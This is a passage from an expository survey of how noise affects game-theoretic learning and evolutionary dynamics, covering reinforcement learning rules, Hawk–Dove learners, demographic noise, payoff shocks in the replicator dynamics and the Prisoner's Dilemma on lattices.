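The mean-field approximation has a stable rest point at p = 0.37. Full cooperation is also a rest point, but an unstable one, since p falls whenever it is slightly below 1. The random process, however, can settle only at full cooperation, because no other pair of actions satisfies both players. At p = 0.37 they continue to have both good and bad results, so their probabilities keep moving. From there, the probability that both cooperate in every future round is about 0.15 percent if α is 0.5 and about 10⁻¹³⁶ if α is 0.01. The process can also reach full cooperation after rounds in which one or both players defect, but this takes a very long time when α is small.

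Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, characterised this model fully for two-player, two-strategy games and showed that the equation for the expected motion cannot, in general, describe the model's long-run behaviour. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, found that fast learners soon reach their long-run behaviour, while slow learners first go through two distinct phases. They also found that a little randomness in the players' decisions can greatly change the outcome. In our example, a player who sometimes defects by mistake disappoints a partner who has become certain to cooperate. Full cooperation is then no longer absorbing, and slow learners should spend most of their time near 0.37 after all.

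### Steps that shrink over time

A player's risk of getting stuck with a poor action depends on the step staying constant. In the rule of Erev and Roth, which economists use to describe behaviour in experiments, each action has a propensity, and the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff r to the propensity of the action just played. If Q is the sum of the player's propensities before this update, the probability of that action moves towards 1 by a fraction r/(Q + r) of the remaining distance. This is Cross's rule with a step that shrinks roughly like 1/n after n rounds, because Q grows by the payoff in each round.

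With two equally good actions, the probability of action 1 is again a martingale, but it no longer has to go to 0 or 1. The variances of its changes shrink like 1/n² and have a finite sum, so the player can settle at a mixture. If both propensities start at r, every final probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The equation predicts that the player stays at one half, which is the average final probability, but almost every run ends at some other value.

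Steps of order 1/n can still add up to any distance, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. In the game of Hopkins and Posch, a player who has so far chosen only D has a probability of choosing U that shrinks like 1/n, which is too slow for the player to avoid U forever. Under Cross's rule this probability shrinks exponentially, so the expected number of further trials of U is finite.

Hopkins and Posch proved that Erev–Roth learners who start with positive propensities have zero probability of converging to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, the same is true of any equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator equation, meaning that small deviations from it grow exponentially. Earlier writers had claimed parts of this by citing a general theorem on random processes near unstable points. Hopkins and Posch point out that the theorem does not apply at states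 where each player uses only one action, because it requires noise in every direction and there is none in the direction of an action with probability zero.

Even a step proportional to 1/n does not always ensure that a player finds the better action. In Arthur's variant, players rescale their propensities after each round so that the sum is always nC, for some constant C. If the player keeps choosing D, which pays 1, the probability of U then shrinks like n^(−1/C). These probabilities have a finite sum when C is below 1, so the player may never return to U. Hopkins and Posch cite a proof that this happens with positive probability. The equations for Arthur's rule and the Erev–Roth rule have the same rest points and, in this game, the same local stability, but only the Erev–Roth rule guarantees that the player finds the better action.

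Hopkins and Posch proved that Erev–Roth learners converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one in games whose payoffs can be rescaled to give the players a common interest, such as the Stag Hunt. They also report Beggs's proof that these learners reach the mixed equilibrium in two-strategy games with constant total payoffs and a unique equilibrium. One such game is Matching Pennies with 2 for winning and 1 for losing, where Cross's rule instead leads to a pure state. The drawback of the Erev–Roth rule's shrinking steps is that a player with a million rounds of experience hardly reacts when the opponent's behaviour changes.

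### Two Hawk–Dove players who start alike

Another way to reduce noise is to keep the step constant and let players observe more rounds before each update. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) applied the batch learning described for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to a Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 1 and a cost of fighting of 2. Each of two players keeps a score for Hawk and one for Dove, updates both after every N rounds and uses the logit rule with sensitivity β = 0.01.

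As Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe, logit choice based on accumulated payoffs also leads to the replicator equation. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of choosing Hawk, the equation is

dx/dt = βx(1 − x)(½ − y), dy/dt = βy(1 − y)(½ − x),

with one unit of time for each update. If both players start at 0.1, the equation treats them identically, and both probabilities rise to one half. In the simulations, the players followed this path at first but did not stay near its end. They separated until one almost always played Hawk and the other almost always played Dove. Which of them became the Hawk was random.

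The rest point at (½, ½) is a *saddle*, which attracts in one direction and repels in another. Close to it, the deviation of x from one half changes at a rate of −β/4 times the deviation of y, and vice versa. The sum of the two deviations therefore shrinks at rate β/4, while their difference grows at rate β/4. A player who happens to play Hawk slightly more often makes Dove more attractive to the other player, which makes Hawk more attractive to the first. Players who start exactly alike still come to differ, because they see different samples of each other's choices. These sampling errors change each probability by a random amount with variance β²/(64N) per update.

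The initial difference is thus proportional to 1/√N and grows exponentially, so the time it takes to become large increases only with ln N. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues derived the average time until the distance |x − y|/√2 first exceeds R, starting at the saddle. For this game and large N, it is approximately

(2/β) · [ln(16NR²/β) + 1.96] updates.

For R = 0.1, this gives about 1,400 updates with batches of 10 rounds and about 2,300 with batches of 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in the batch size adds about 460 updates. The theory agreed well with the simulations. The time until both players were within 0.00001 of a pure strategy also grew like ln N.

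The same game has a stable mixture in a single population, because x and y are always equal there and the saddle attracts along the line x = y. For two separate populations of 1,000 whose members compare payoffs in pairs, the formulas of Realpe-Gomez and colleagues give an average time of about 9 units to move 0.1 away from the rest point. For a single population of 1,000, the average is about 25,000 units and grows exponentially with N.

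They found a similar contrast among ten players who each have three neighbours in a network. A player does best to contribute if no neighbour does, and to free-ride otherwise. If the players start out alike, the equation leads to a state in which all are equally likely to contribute. But sampling errors make them drift apart, and each settles on either contributing or free-riding.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the size of each update also matters. Solutions of the replicator equation circle the centre, but learners who change their probabilities in discrete steps move along a tangent to the circle and end up slightly outside it. With β = 0.1, every update increases their distance from the centre by about 0.17 percent, so the escape time grows more slowly than N. This effect is cancelled if learners discard about 0.17 percent of their old scores at each update. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found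 that the escape time then grows almost exactly in proportion to N, as in neutral population cycles.

From their examples, Realpe-Gomez and colleagues conclude that learners seem to reach pure strategies only if the equation leads there, whereas populations can lose a strategy by chance alone. The result for learners depends on players knowing what the other action would have earned. If two actions always have the same payoff, both scores rise equally and the player's probabilities do not change. Under Cross's rule, players see only the payoff of the action they chose, and chance alone eventually leads them to a pure strategy.

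### Forgetting and deliberate exploration

If the Hawk–Dove players lose a fraction λ of their old scores at each update, the corners are no longer rest points. A player needs a large difference between the two scores to remain almost certain of Hawk, and this difference shrinks unless new payoffs renew it. The players may still separate. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that (½, ½) becomes stable only if λ exceeds β/4, the rate at which differences between the players grow. When λ is β/8, the equation leads to a state where one player chooses Hawk 98 percent of the time and the other 2 percent.

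Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, found the same condition in a much broader setting. In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine their payoffs and also which situation they will face next. Each player estimates the long-term value of every action and adjusts the probabilities much more slowly than these estimates. A bonus for keeping several actions in use, proportional to the entropy of the player's choices, encourages exploration. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an action and a reference action, and let D be the difference between their estimated values. The equation is then

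dz/dt = D − ηz,

where η is the strength of exploration. Exploration has the same effect as forgetting here, since a past advantage loses its influence over a time of about 1/η.

Geng and colleagues proved that, without exploration, no rest point at which every player uses all actions can be asymptotically stable, that is, attract all solutions that start nearby. If players care only about immediate payoffs, a player's D depends on what the others do and not on that player's own z. A region of starting points then keeps its volume as the solutions evolve, so it can stretch in one direction and compress in another but cannot shrink to a point. At the saddle in Hawk–Dove, for example, one deviation grows at rate β/4 and another shrinks at the same rate. When players also care about future payoffs, a suitably weighted volume is preserved instead. Exploration subtracts η from every growth rate,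 so a rest point becomes stable exactly when η exceeds the largest of them.

Geng and colleagues tested this in a version of Matching Pennies that alternates between two situations with opposite winners. Without exploration, and with players who value the future highly, the equation was chaotic. Simulated learners followed its solution for a while and then diverged, even with a step size of 10⁻⁷. With exploration (η = 0.1), ten solutions from different starting points all spiralled into the state where both players choose each side half the time.

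Exploration can also remove a stable rest point. In another of their games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. After any defection, neither player earns anything until the game recovers, which has a 5 percent chance of happening each round. With weak exploration (η = 0.5), about half of the starting points led to cooperation and the rest to defection. At η = 1.5, all of them led to cooperation. Even stronger exploration made cooperation less frequent again, because it weakens every preference, including the one for cooperating.

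These results are for the equation, and real learners with a constant step keep fluctuating around its rest points. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, proved a result for the random process itself. They added a small pull towards a fixed mixture to Cross's rule, which turns the replicator equation into one with mutation. If this equation has an asymptotically stable rest point, their learners return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often, even with a constant step. The pull moves the rest point away from the exact Nash equilibrium, but weakening the pull can make the difference as small as desired.

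How weak the pull can be depends on the step, as the player with two equally good actions shows. Let the pull add αM(½ − x) to the probability in each round. The equation now has a single rest point at x = ½, which attracts every solution for any positive M. But for small steps, the long-run distribution of x is approximately proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(M/(αr²) − 1).

The long-run distribution of the player's choice probability peaks at one half if M is above αr², is flat if M equals αr², and peaks at 0 and 1 if M is smaller. With a payoff of r = 1 and a step of α = 0.01, a pull of M = 0.1 keeps the probability within about 0.11 of one half most of the time. At M = 0.001, the player spends long periods choosing almost only one action and then almost only the other.

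## Noise that favours one strategy when selection is weak or absent

If a learner's two actions always give the same payoff, every mixture of them is a rest point of the mean-field equation. Chance moves the learner along this line of rest points without favouring either end. With three or more strategies, a line of rest points can lie inside a larger state space, and chance also pushes the population off the line. The mean dynamic leads back to the line, but often to a slightly different point. If these displacements do not cancel on average, they favour one strategy even though the mean-field equation gives it no advantage.

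### Kicks off the line

Suppose that the mean dynamic leads from every state to some point on a curve of rest points, and let π(x) be the point that a population at x would reach if chance stopped acting. Without chance, π(x) stays constant. Chance moves x in all directions, and the average change in π(x) follows from the same Taylor expansion as the gap between the average of F and F of the average. Per unit of time it is

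(1/2N) · Σ Qⱼₖ · ∂²π/∂xⱼ∂xₖ,

summed over all pairs j and k, where Q is the noise matrix from the covariance formula in Hawk–Dove. The displacement is therefore zero if π is linear.

Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, gave explicit formulas for these derivatives, building on a theorem Katzenberger proved in 1991. They also described three geometric causes of bias. The angle at which paths return to the curve may vary along it, the curve may bend, or the paths may bend.

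Payoffs may also push the population slowly along the curve, with a strength ε. The position z on the curve then follows approximately

dz/dt = εS(z) + B(z)/N + noise of size 1/√N,

where S describes the effect of payoffs and B/N is the average displacement due to kicks. If S and B have opposite signs, chance can reverse the direction of selection, but only if ε is at most of order 1/N.

### Producers who breed more slowly

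*Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) studies such a reversal in a population whose size can change. Some microbes produce a public good, a substance that helps all nearby microbes, including non-producers. Non-producers reproduce at a basic rate b and producers at b(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction by which production lowers the basic rate. The public good raises everyone's reproduction rate equally, and crowding raises everyone's death rate.

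In the mean-field equation, the ratio of producers to non-producers shrinks at rate εb, so producers always disappear. But a population of only producers would be larger than one of only non-producers. Let N_x and N_y be the sizes of these two populations, respectively, both calculated at zero cost. As an example, we take N_x = 1,500 and N_y = 1,000.

At zero cost, the equation has a line of rest points between these two populations. If chance makes the population too large or too small, both types shrink or grow at the same rate per individual, so their shares stay the same as it returns to the line. Chance does not change the producers' share on average, because every individual is equally likely to reproduce or die. The share is therefore a martingale, and a single newcomer's chance of taking over equals its initial share. In the example, this is 1/N_y = 0.100 percent for a producer among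 non-producers and 1/N_x = 0.067 percent for a non-producer among producers, so producers have the advantage by this measure.

Constable and colleagues explain the advantage by following the number of producers, which does rise on average. In the example, a population with equal shares has 1,200 members, 600 of them producers. If the producers' share is equally likely to move to 40 or 60 percent, the number of producers becomes 462 or 750, an average of 606.

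With a positive cost, a producer is still more likely to take over than a non-producer if

ε < (1/N_y) · ln(N_x/N_y).

The condition follows from the producers' probability of taking over, (e^(Sp) − 1)/(e^S − 1), where p is their initial share and S = εN_y. Setting p to 1/N_y for a lone producer and to 1 − 1/N_x for a lone non-producer gives the condition. In the example, the cost must be below 0.04 percent of the birth rate. If both populations are 50 times smaller, the limit is 2 percent. Constable and colleagues found that the condition agreed well with simulations, but they consider such small populations unrealistic for well-mixed yeast.

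### Many small patches

The condition is easier to meet if the microbes live in many small patches and rarely migrate. In each patch, one type then takes over before the next migrant arrives. A patch of producers holds more individuals and so sends out more migrants, in proportion to N_x. Producers therefore spread from patch to patch if N_x times a producer's chance of taking over a patch exceeds N_y times a non-producer's chance. The ratio N_x/N_y now enters twice, and the limit on the cost doubles:

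ε < (2/N_y) · ln(N_x/N_y).

N_y is now the number of non-producers in one patch, so the total population can be as large as we like. Constable and colleagues simulated 10,000 patches with a production cost of 2 percent. The producers increased along a smooth path that looked deterministic, although the mean-field equation predicted their extinction. The effect breaks down if individuals migrate too much or the public good spreads too quickly between patches, because the patches then behave like one large population.

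Yeast may be an example. Some strains make invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so neighbouring cells benefit too. In an experiment on an agar plate, non-producers started as 1 percent of the yeast and became undetectable after about 800 generations. Constable and colleagues consider this qualitatively consistent with their model. But the model leaves out that producers keep some of the sugar they release, which would help them even without noise.

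### Easier to invade is not the same as more common

McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, object to measuring a strategy's advantage by a single mutant's chance of taking over. If every individual is equally likely to mutate, a population of 1,500 producers generates 1.5 times as many mutants as one of 1,000 non-producers. When production has no cost, this exactly offsets the lower chance that each non-producer mutant takes over. If mutations are rare, the population therefore spends half its time with producers and half with non-producers.

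A small cost then makes producers the less common type. At a cost of 0.03 percent in our example, a lone producer is still more likely to take over (0.086 percent) than a lone non-producer (0.077 percent), but the population consists of producers only 43 percent of the time. McLeod and Day derived the stationary distribution for a version of this model with mutation, and it favours non-producers at every positive cost and any population size.

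They found that chance can still make a helpful type more common in other models, through the ratio T/n, where T is the rate of births and deaths per individual and n is the population density. When T/n is high, chance changes the types' shares quickly, and as in Matching Pennies, the population tends to stay longer where the noise is weaker. In the model of Constable and colleagues, a larger population also has more births and deaths per individual, and the two effects on T/n cancel exactly.

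McLeod and Day broke this balance by adding the same constant to everyone's birth and death rates. The mean-field equation stayed the same, but noise became weaker as helpers became more common. In simulations, helpers were the more common type if the habitat was small enough, even though helping put them at a disadvantage. The result also depends on the mutation rate, because the difference in noise matters only if mutation keeps the population mixed.

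When helping has no cost, chance favours individuals who lower others' death rate, because the population grows and turnover falls. If they instead raise others' birth rate, both population size and turnover rise, and chance can favour or disfavour helpers. An intermediate amount of help can even be the most common.

The objection is weaker when populations live in patches. A larger population produces more mutants that might replace it, but also sends out more migrants that can take over other patches. McLeod and Day accept that, for this reason, a trait that is neutral within groups can still spread between them.

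### Hawks, Doves and players who toss a coin

The other example has a fixed population size. In Hawk–Dove, an opponent faces the same odds whether half the population are Hawks and half Doves or everyone tosses a coin before each contest. The replicator equation favours neither arrangement, so it does not determine whether a population will consist of pure or mixed players. Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that the mixed type is more likely in a finite population. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, compared the two arrangements in a series of models, including a finite-population Hawk–Dove game, and concluded that selection distinguishes between them in subtle ways.

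We can calculate the effect for the symmetric game with a prize of 1 and a fighting cost of 2, where players copy another player with probability one half plus half that player's payoff advantage. Let h, d and m be the shares of Hawks, Doves and mixed players, and let u = h − d. A Hawk earns u/4 less than a mixed player, and a Dove earns u/4 more. When u is zero, all three earn the same, so the states with equally many Hawks and Doves form a line of rest points, from a population of only mixed players to one of half Hawks and half Doves.

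Off the line, the more common of the two pure types earns less than the mixed players. The population's average payoff is therefore u²/4 below that of a mixed player, so the mixed share grows at a relative rate of u²/4 whether Hawks or Doves are in excess. Suppose that all three types have equal shares and chance turns a tenth of the population from Doves into Hawks. The equation then returns the population to the line with a mixed share of 34.4 percent instead of 33.3 percent. The reverse change, from Hawks into Doves, gives the same result. Here the bias comes from curved return paths, along which hd/m² stays constant.

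The variance formula from Hawk–Dove, Q/(2aN), gives the size of these fluctuations. If y is the share of Doves, Q is 2y and a is y/2, so the average of u² is 2/N everywhere on the line. The mixed share therefore grows at an average relative rate of 1/(2N). Chance also changes m directly, with a variance of m(1 − m)/N per unit of time. Both effects are proportional to 1/N, so the outcome does not depend on N.

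The probability that the mixed type takes over can be found from (1 − m)², the square of the share of pure players. On average, the growth of m lowers this quantity by m(1 − m)/N per unit of time and the random changes in m raise it by the same amount, so its expected value stays constant. It ends at 0 if the mixed type takes over and at 1 if it dies out, so a mixed type with starting share m takes over with probability 1 − (1 − m)². When the three types start with equal shares, this is 56 percent, compared with 33 percent if payoffs made no difference.

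This calculation lets players meet themselves. For the pedestrians, the resulting error faded as N grew, but here it doesn't, because a payoff difference of order 1/N is as large as the effect we are measuring. A Hawk that cannot meet itself meets slightly fewer Hawks, and its payoff rises by about 0.75/N. A Dove's payoff falls by about 0.25/N, and a mixed player's stays the same. On balance the pure players gain, and the probability that the mixed type takes over becomes

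1 − γ(2, y)/γ(2, ½), with γ(2, z) = 1 − (1 + z)e^(−z),

where γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. From equal shares, this is about 51 percent for any large population.

Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, had already found that a finite population size both favours and disfavours the mixed type, and that the two effects are of equal order, so neither can be said to predominate. In their simulations, the mixed type evolved much less often than earlier work had reported. The probability that it evolved depended on the population size, the type of competition and the strategies present at the start.

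If the mixed type dies out, Hawks and Doves coexist for a time that grows exponentially with N. A single mixed newcomer in such a population takes over with a probability of about 1.7/N, compared with 1/N without the bias. A lone Hawk in a population of mixed players takes over with a probability that shrinks exponentially with N, because Hawks earn less relative to the mixed type as they spread, and there are no Doves to balance them. If only these three types exist and mutations are rare enough, a large population therefore spends almost all its time with everyone playing the mixed strategy.

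Other kinds of mixed player can change this. Suppose that everyone plays Hawk with a probability below one half, though not all with the same probability. Then types closer to one half earn more by an amount that does not depend on N, and in the long run a large population stays within about 1/√N of the equilibrium mixture. If some pure Hawks are also present, they can bring the overall frequency of Hawk up to one half, and the payoff differences among the other types almost vanish. Types closer to one half still have an advantage, but only of order 1/N, so a population of Hawks and players who mostly play Dove can last for a long time.

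### Effects that fade and effects that only slow down

Starting from equal shares, the three-type population takes about N units of time on average to lose either the mixed type or both pure types. If each player reconsiders once a day, the average is a little under three years for 1,000 players and about 2,800 years for a million. Over much shorter times, the mean-field prediction is accurate, and the population stays near the point on the line that it reached first.

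Popovic and Peuckert (2018), in *Diffusion Dynamics on the Coexistence Subspace in a Stochastic Evolutionary Game*, found the same scaling in a model with two specialists and a generalist. Each specialist can reproduce in only one of two environments, while the generalist is half as fit as the successful specialist in both. The model draws an environment at random each time an individual is replaced. The difference between the specialists' shares soon settles near a fixed value, and the generalist's share then drifts along a line. The first extinction takes on the order of N² replacements, or N units of time. In simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 individuals, the number of replacements before the first extinction, divided by N², had very similar distributions.

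The producers' advantage depends much more on population size. At a production cost of 0.03 percent, producers invade more easily than non-producers when N_y is 1,000 and N_x is 1,500, but not when both populations are ten times larger. *How Randomness Can Flip Evolution*, Williams's summary of work by Bhat and Guttal, reports that more general equations for finite populations also allow reversals.

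The mixed players' advantage is just as fragile if tossing a coin has a cost. With 1,000 players, a cost of about 0.85/N per contest is less than a thousandth of the prize, yet it lowers the mixed players' chance of taking over from equal shares to 33 percent, down from 51. With any fixed cost, their chance goes to zero as N grows. Without a cost, there is a line of rest points because a mixed player's expected payoff is always the weighted average of the pure strategies' payoffs, so mixed players earn exactly as much as pure ones wherever those payoffs are equal.

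## Shared payoff shocks and fixed neighbours

In most of the models so far, chance acted on each player separately, so its effects shrank or slowed down as the population grew. That pattern fails if a shock such as bad weather hits everyone who uses a strategy at the same time, or if players keep meeting the same few neighbours. In both cases, adding players does not bring the population's behaviour closer to the mean-field prediction.

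### Shocks that hit a whole strategy

In 1992, Fudenberg and Harris proposed a version of the replicator equation with shared shocks. Let Zᵢ be the number of players who use strategy i and uᵢ their average payoff at the current population state. In the notation of Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, the model is

dZᵢ = Zᵢ(uᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ).

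Over a short time dt, the group playing strategy i grows by the fraction uᵢdt plus a random fraction with mean zero and variance σᵢ²dt, where σᵢ is the strategy's volatility. All players of strategy i receive the same shock, and different strategies receive independent ones. Without shocks, the strategies' shares follow the replicator equation.

When a group grows by a fraction δ, the logarithm of its size changes by ln(1 + δ), or about δ − δ²/2. The average of δ is uᵢdt and the average of δ² is about σᵢ²dt, so ln Zᵢ rises at an average rate of uᵢ − σᵢ²/2. Volatility is costly because growth multiplies. A group that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent ends up at 75 percent of its original size. The ratio of two shares equals the ratio of the two group sizes, and so

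d ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = [uᵢ − uⱼ − ½(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)]dt + σᵢdWᵢ − σⱼdWⱼ.

Suppose that a risky strategy's expected payoff is always 0.1 higher than a safe one's, but its volatility is 0.6 against 0.2. Half the difference in variances is (0.36 − 0.04)/2 = 0.16, which exceeds 0.1. The log ratio of the risky share to the safe share therefore drifts at −0.06, and the risky strategy dies out despite its higher expected payoff. If the two strategies start with equal shares, the probability that the risky one is in the majority is 38 percent after 10 units of time, 17 percent after 100 and 0.1 percent after 1,000.

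Averaging gives the wrong answer here in two ways. The replicator equation ignores the shocks and predicts that everyone will play the risky strategy. A more careful modeller might calculate the expected change in the risky strategy's share x with the shocks included, which is

x(1 − x)(0.14 − 0.4x) per unit of time.

This equation has a stable rest point at 35 percent, but the process does not stay there either. When x is small, it grows by 14 percent per unit of time on average, and its relative changes have a variance of 0.4. The average growth rate of its logarithm is the mean growth rate minus half the variance, which is 0.14 − 0.2 = −0.06, as before.

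None of these formulas depends on the population size. If the shocks were independent across players, as the sampled payoffs in Hawk–Dove were, the variance of a group's growth would be inversely proportional to its size. With 1,000 players of each strategy, the penalty for volatility would be 0.00016 instead of 0.16.

### A game with adjusted payoffs

The formula for the log ratio points to a modified game, in which σᵢ²/2 is subtracted from every payoff of strategy i. Hofbauer and Imhof proved that a strategy dies out with probability one if it is strictly dominated in this game, meaning that some other strategy or mixture does better against every opponent. A strict equilibrium of the modified game attracts the process from nearby states with a probability close to one. This improved on a result in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Imhof, 2005), which required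 a strict equilibrium's advantage to exceed its full variance σᵢ².

Imhof applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that defection always pays 1 more than cooperation, as it did for the two learners with aspirations. Cooperation still takes over from any mixed starting point if the variance of the defectors' shocks is more than 2 greater than the variance of the cooperators' shocks. Imhof considers this reasonable, since a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors, and suggests that the model may explain the spread of cooperation. But the condition compares only the defectors' advantage with the difference in variances, so the same shocks would eliminate defectors even if mutual cooperation paid less than mutual defection.

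If the game has a stable mixture, the process never converges to it, because shocks keep moving the shares. In Hawk–Dove with a prize of 1 and a fighting cost of 4, Hofbauer and Imhof's formulas give a stationary distribution proportional to

x^(γm − 1) · (1 − x)^(γ(1 − m) − 1), with γ = 4/(σ_H² + σ_D²),

where x is the share of Hawks and m is the mixed equilibrium of the modified game. If both volatilities are 0.2, m is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the unmodified equation is a good guide. If Hawks have a volatility of 0.6 instead, the long-run average falls to 17 percent Hawks and the standard deviation rises to 0.11. If both volatilities are 1, the average is 25 percent again, but the density is highest at the edge without Hawks.

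Rock–Paper–Scissors had a critical population size above which the average drift turned inwards. With shared shocks, it has a critical volatility instead. For a win of 1, a loss of s and equal volatilities σ, the stationary distribution is proportional to (xyz)^((1 − s)/(3σ²) − 1) if s is below 1. At s = 0.8, this distribution peaks at the centre if σ is below 0.26 and at the edges if σ is higher. If s is 1 or more, no stationary distribution over mixtures exists.

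In a coordination game with small enough shocks, the process converges to one of the uniform populations, and chance determines which. In our Stag Hunt, for example, Stag remains a strict equilibrium unless its shock variance exceeds Hare's by 2 or more. There is no long-run selection between the uniform populations, because the model has no experimentation to move the population out of a uniform state.

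### Growth, imitation and learning

The correction for variance depends on what the payoff measures. The model assumes that shocks in successive moments are independent and that uᵢ is the average fractional growth over a short period. If the shocks vary smoothly over time, however quickly, ln Zᵢ changes at the rate uᵢ plus the current shock, which averages out and leaves no correction. The two cases are described by Itô and Stratonovich equations, respectively. Hofbauer and Imhof show that in the Stratonovich version the modified game is the original one, so the risky strategy in our example would take over. Someone who estimates payoffs from data therefore has to know whether 0.1 is a difference in average growth or in average logarithmic growth.

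It also matters whether the shocks affect the size of a group or the information that players use. In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014), players add up the noisy payoffs they observe for each strategy and choose with probabilities that depend on these scores. Under logit choice with sensitivity 1, the log ratio of two strategies' probabilities is the difference between their scores. The noise is added to this difference, so the log ratio drifts at the true payoff difference, whatever the variances. Bravo and Mertikopoulos proved that, for logit choice and a broader class of rules, dominated strategies die out at any noise level, including those that become dominated only after others have been removed. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) had already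 found this for logit learners.

Imitation gives yet another result. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, studied a large population whose members imitate success while shocks disturb the payoffs. Strict equilibria are stable at any noise level, but dominated strategies can survive if the noise is high. With two strategies, suppose that the share x of the first changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the payoff difference, shocks included. The log ratio then drifts at

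u₁ − u₂ − ½(1 − 2x)(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The correction works against the rarer strategy, so in our example both uniform populations attract the process. The table compares the three models for the risky strategy, starting from equal shares.

| What the shocks affect | Average drift of the log ratio | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of each group | −0.06 | Risky strategy dies out |
| Payoffs that players imitate | 0.1 − 0.2(1 − 2x) | Risky strategy takes over with probability 82% |
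| Payoffs that players add up | 0.1 | Risky strategy takes over |

The replicator equation is the noiseless limit of all three models. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also found that dominated strategies die out at every noise level among imitators who compare cumulative payoffs, as they do among the learners.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice

Fixed neighbours create dependence between players even when all the random events are independent. If players copy those around them, neighbours become more alike than two randomly chosen members of the population. A cooperator then meets more cooperators than a defector does, as the producers of a public good did in their patches. The population average therefore no longer describes the opponents that either type meets.

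Nowak and May introduced the standard example in 1992. Players occupy the squares of a large grid and always either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, and all other payoffs are 0. For b above 1, defection is at least as good as cooperation against every opponent.

In Nowak and May's version, everyone plays their eight neighbours, then all players simultaneously copy the most successful player nearby. A single defector among cooperators earns 8b, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours become defectors. But the corners of the new block earn only 5b, while cooperators just outside earn up to 7. If b is below 7/5, the block shrinks back to one defector, and the cycle repeats. Such regular patterns require all players to update at once and copy without error, so later models let players revise one at a time and with some randomness.

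In Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki's *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, each player has four neighbours and receives the summed payoff from the four games. A player who reconsiders picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the S-shaped rule with sensitivity 1/K, where K measures the noise.

If the four opponents came at random from the whole population, a defector would earn 4bx and a cooperator 4x, where x is the share of cooperators. The mean-field equation is then

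dx/dt = −x(1 − x) · tanh(2x(b − 1)/K),

which is negative for every b above 1, so cooperation always dies out.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that on the lattice, with K = 0.4, cooperators and defectors coexist for b between 0.952 and 1.073. Defectors die out below this range and cooperators die out above it. The result does not depend on the initial state. Because players only copy existing strategies, chance would eventually eliminate one strategy on any finite lattice, but the mixture persists throughout simulations with several hundred thousand players. Making the lattice larger does not restore the mean-field prediction because each player still has only four neighbours.

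The effect is modest on the square lattice, where cooperation survives a temptation of at most about 7 percent. At b = 1.03, cooperators survive only if the noise K is between 0.084 and 1.151. With very large K, payoffs hardly influence who copies whom, and the threshold for b goes to 1. It also goes to 1 as K goes to zero, but this depends on the geometry of the lattice.

In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns 2. A defector next to the block earns b and may switch to cooperation. The defector in the notch between the new cooperator and the block then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, more than either of those neighbours. With little noise, defection spreads into the block.

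The Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, is more favourable to cooperation. Each player again has four neighbours. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each. If a player in an adjacent triangle switches to cooperation, the player at the shared corner earns 3, while the remaining defector in that triangle earns 2b. The defector is then likely to switch too if b is below 3/2. In simulations by Szabó and colleagues, the threshold for b approaches 3/2 as the noise vanishes.

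Cooperation can also survive on networks where a few players, called hubs, have very many neighbours. If a hub defects, its neighbours copy it and its payoff falls, whereas a cooperating hub benefits from being copied. In simulations by Santos and Pacheco, cooperation remained common for every b they tested. *Evolutionary games on graphs* cautions that the mechanism relies on imitation and on payoffs summed over all neighbours, and may not work under other rules.

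More neighbours bring the population closer to the mean-field equation. In another set of simulations by Santos and Pacheco, on a ring with between 4 and about 64 neighbours per player, cooperators survived over a range of b that shrank as the number of neighbours grew. With only two neighbours on a ring, cooperators always die out, because a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 and the defector earns at least b.

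### Tracking pairs

The *pair approximation* extends the mean-field equation by tracking how often each combination of strategies occurs on neighbouring sites. With two strategies, it needs one extra variable κ, and the probabilities that two neighbours both cooperate, or that the first cooperates and the second defects, are

P(CC) = x² + κ and P(CD) = x(1 − x) − κ.

The mean-field equation assumes that κ is zero. If κ is positive, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability q = x + κ/x instead of x.

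To calculate the payoffs of two neighbouring players, we also need the strategies of their other neighbours. The pair approximation assumes that each of these strategies depends only on the strategy of the player directly next to it in the pair. The probability of three given strategies in a row is then P(s₁s₂) · P(s₂s₃)/P(s₂).

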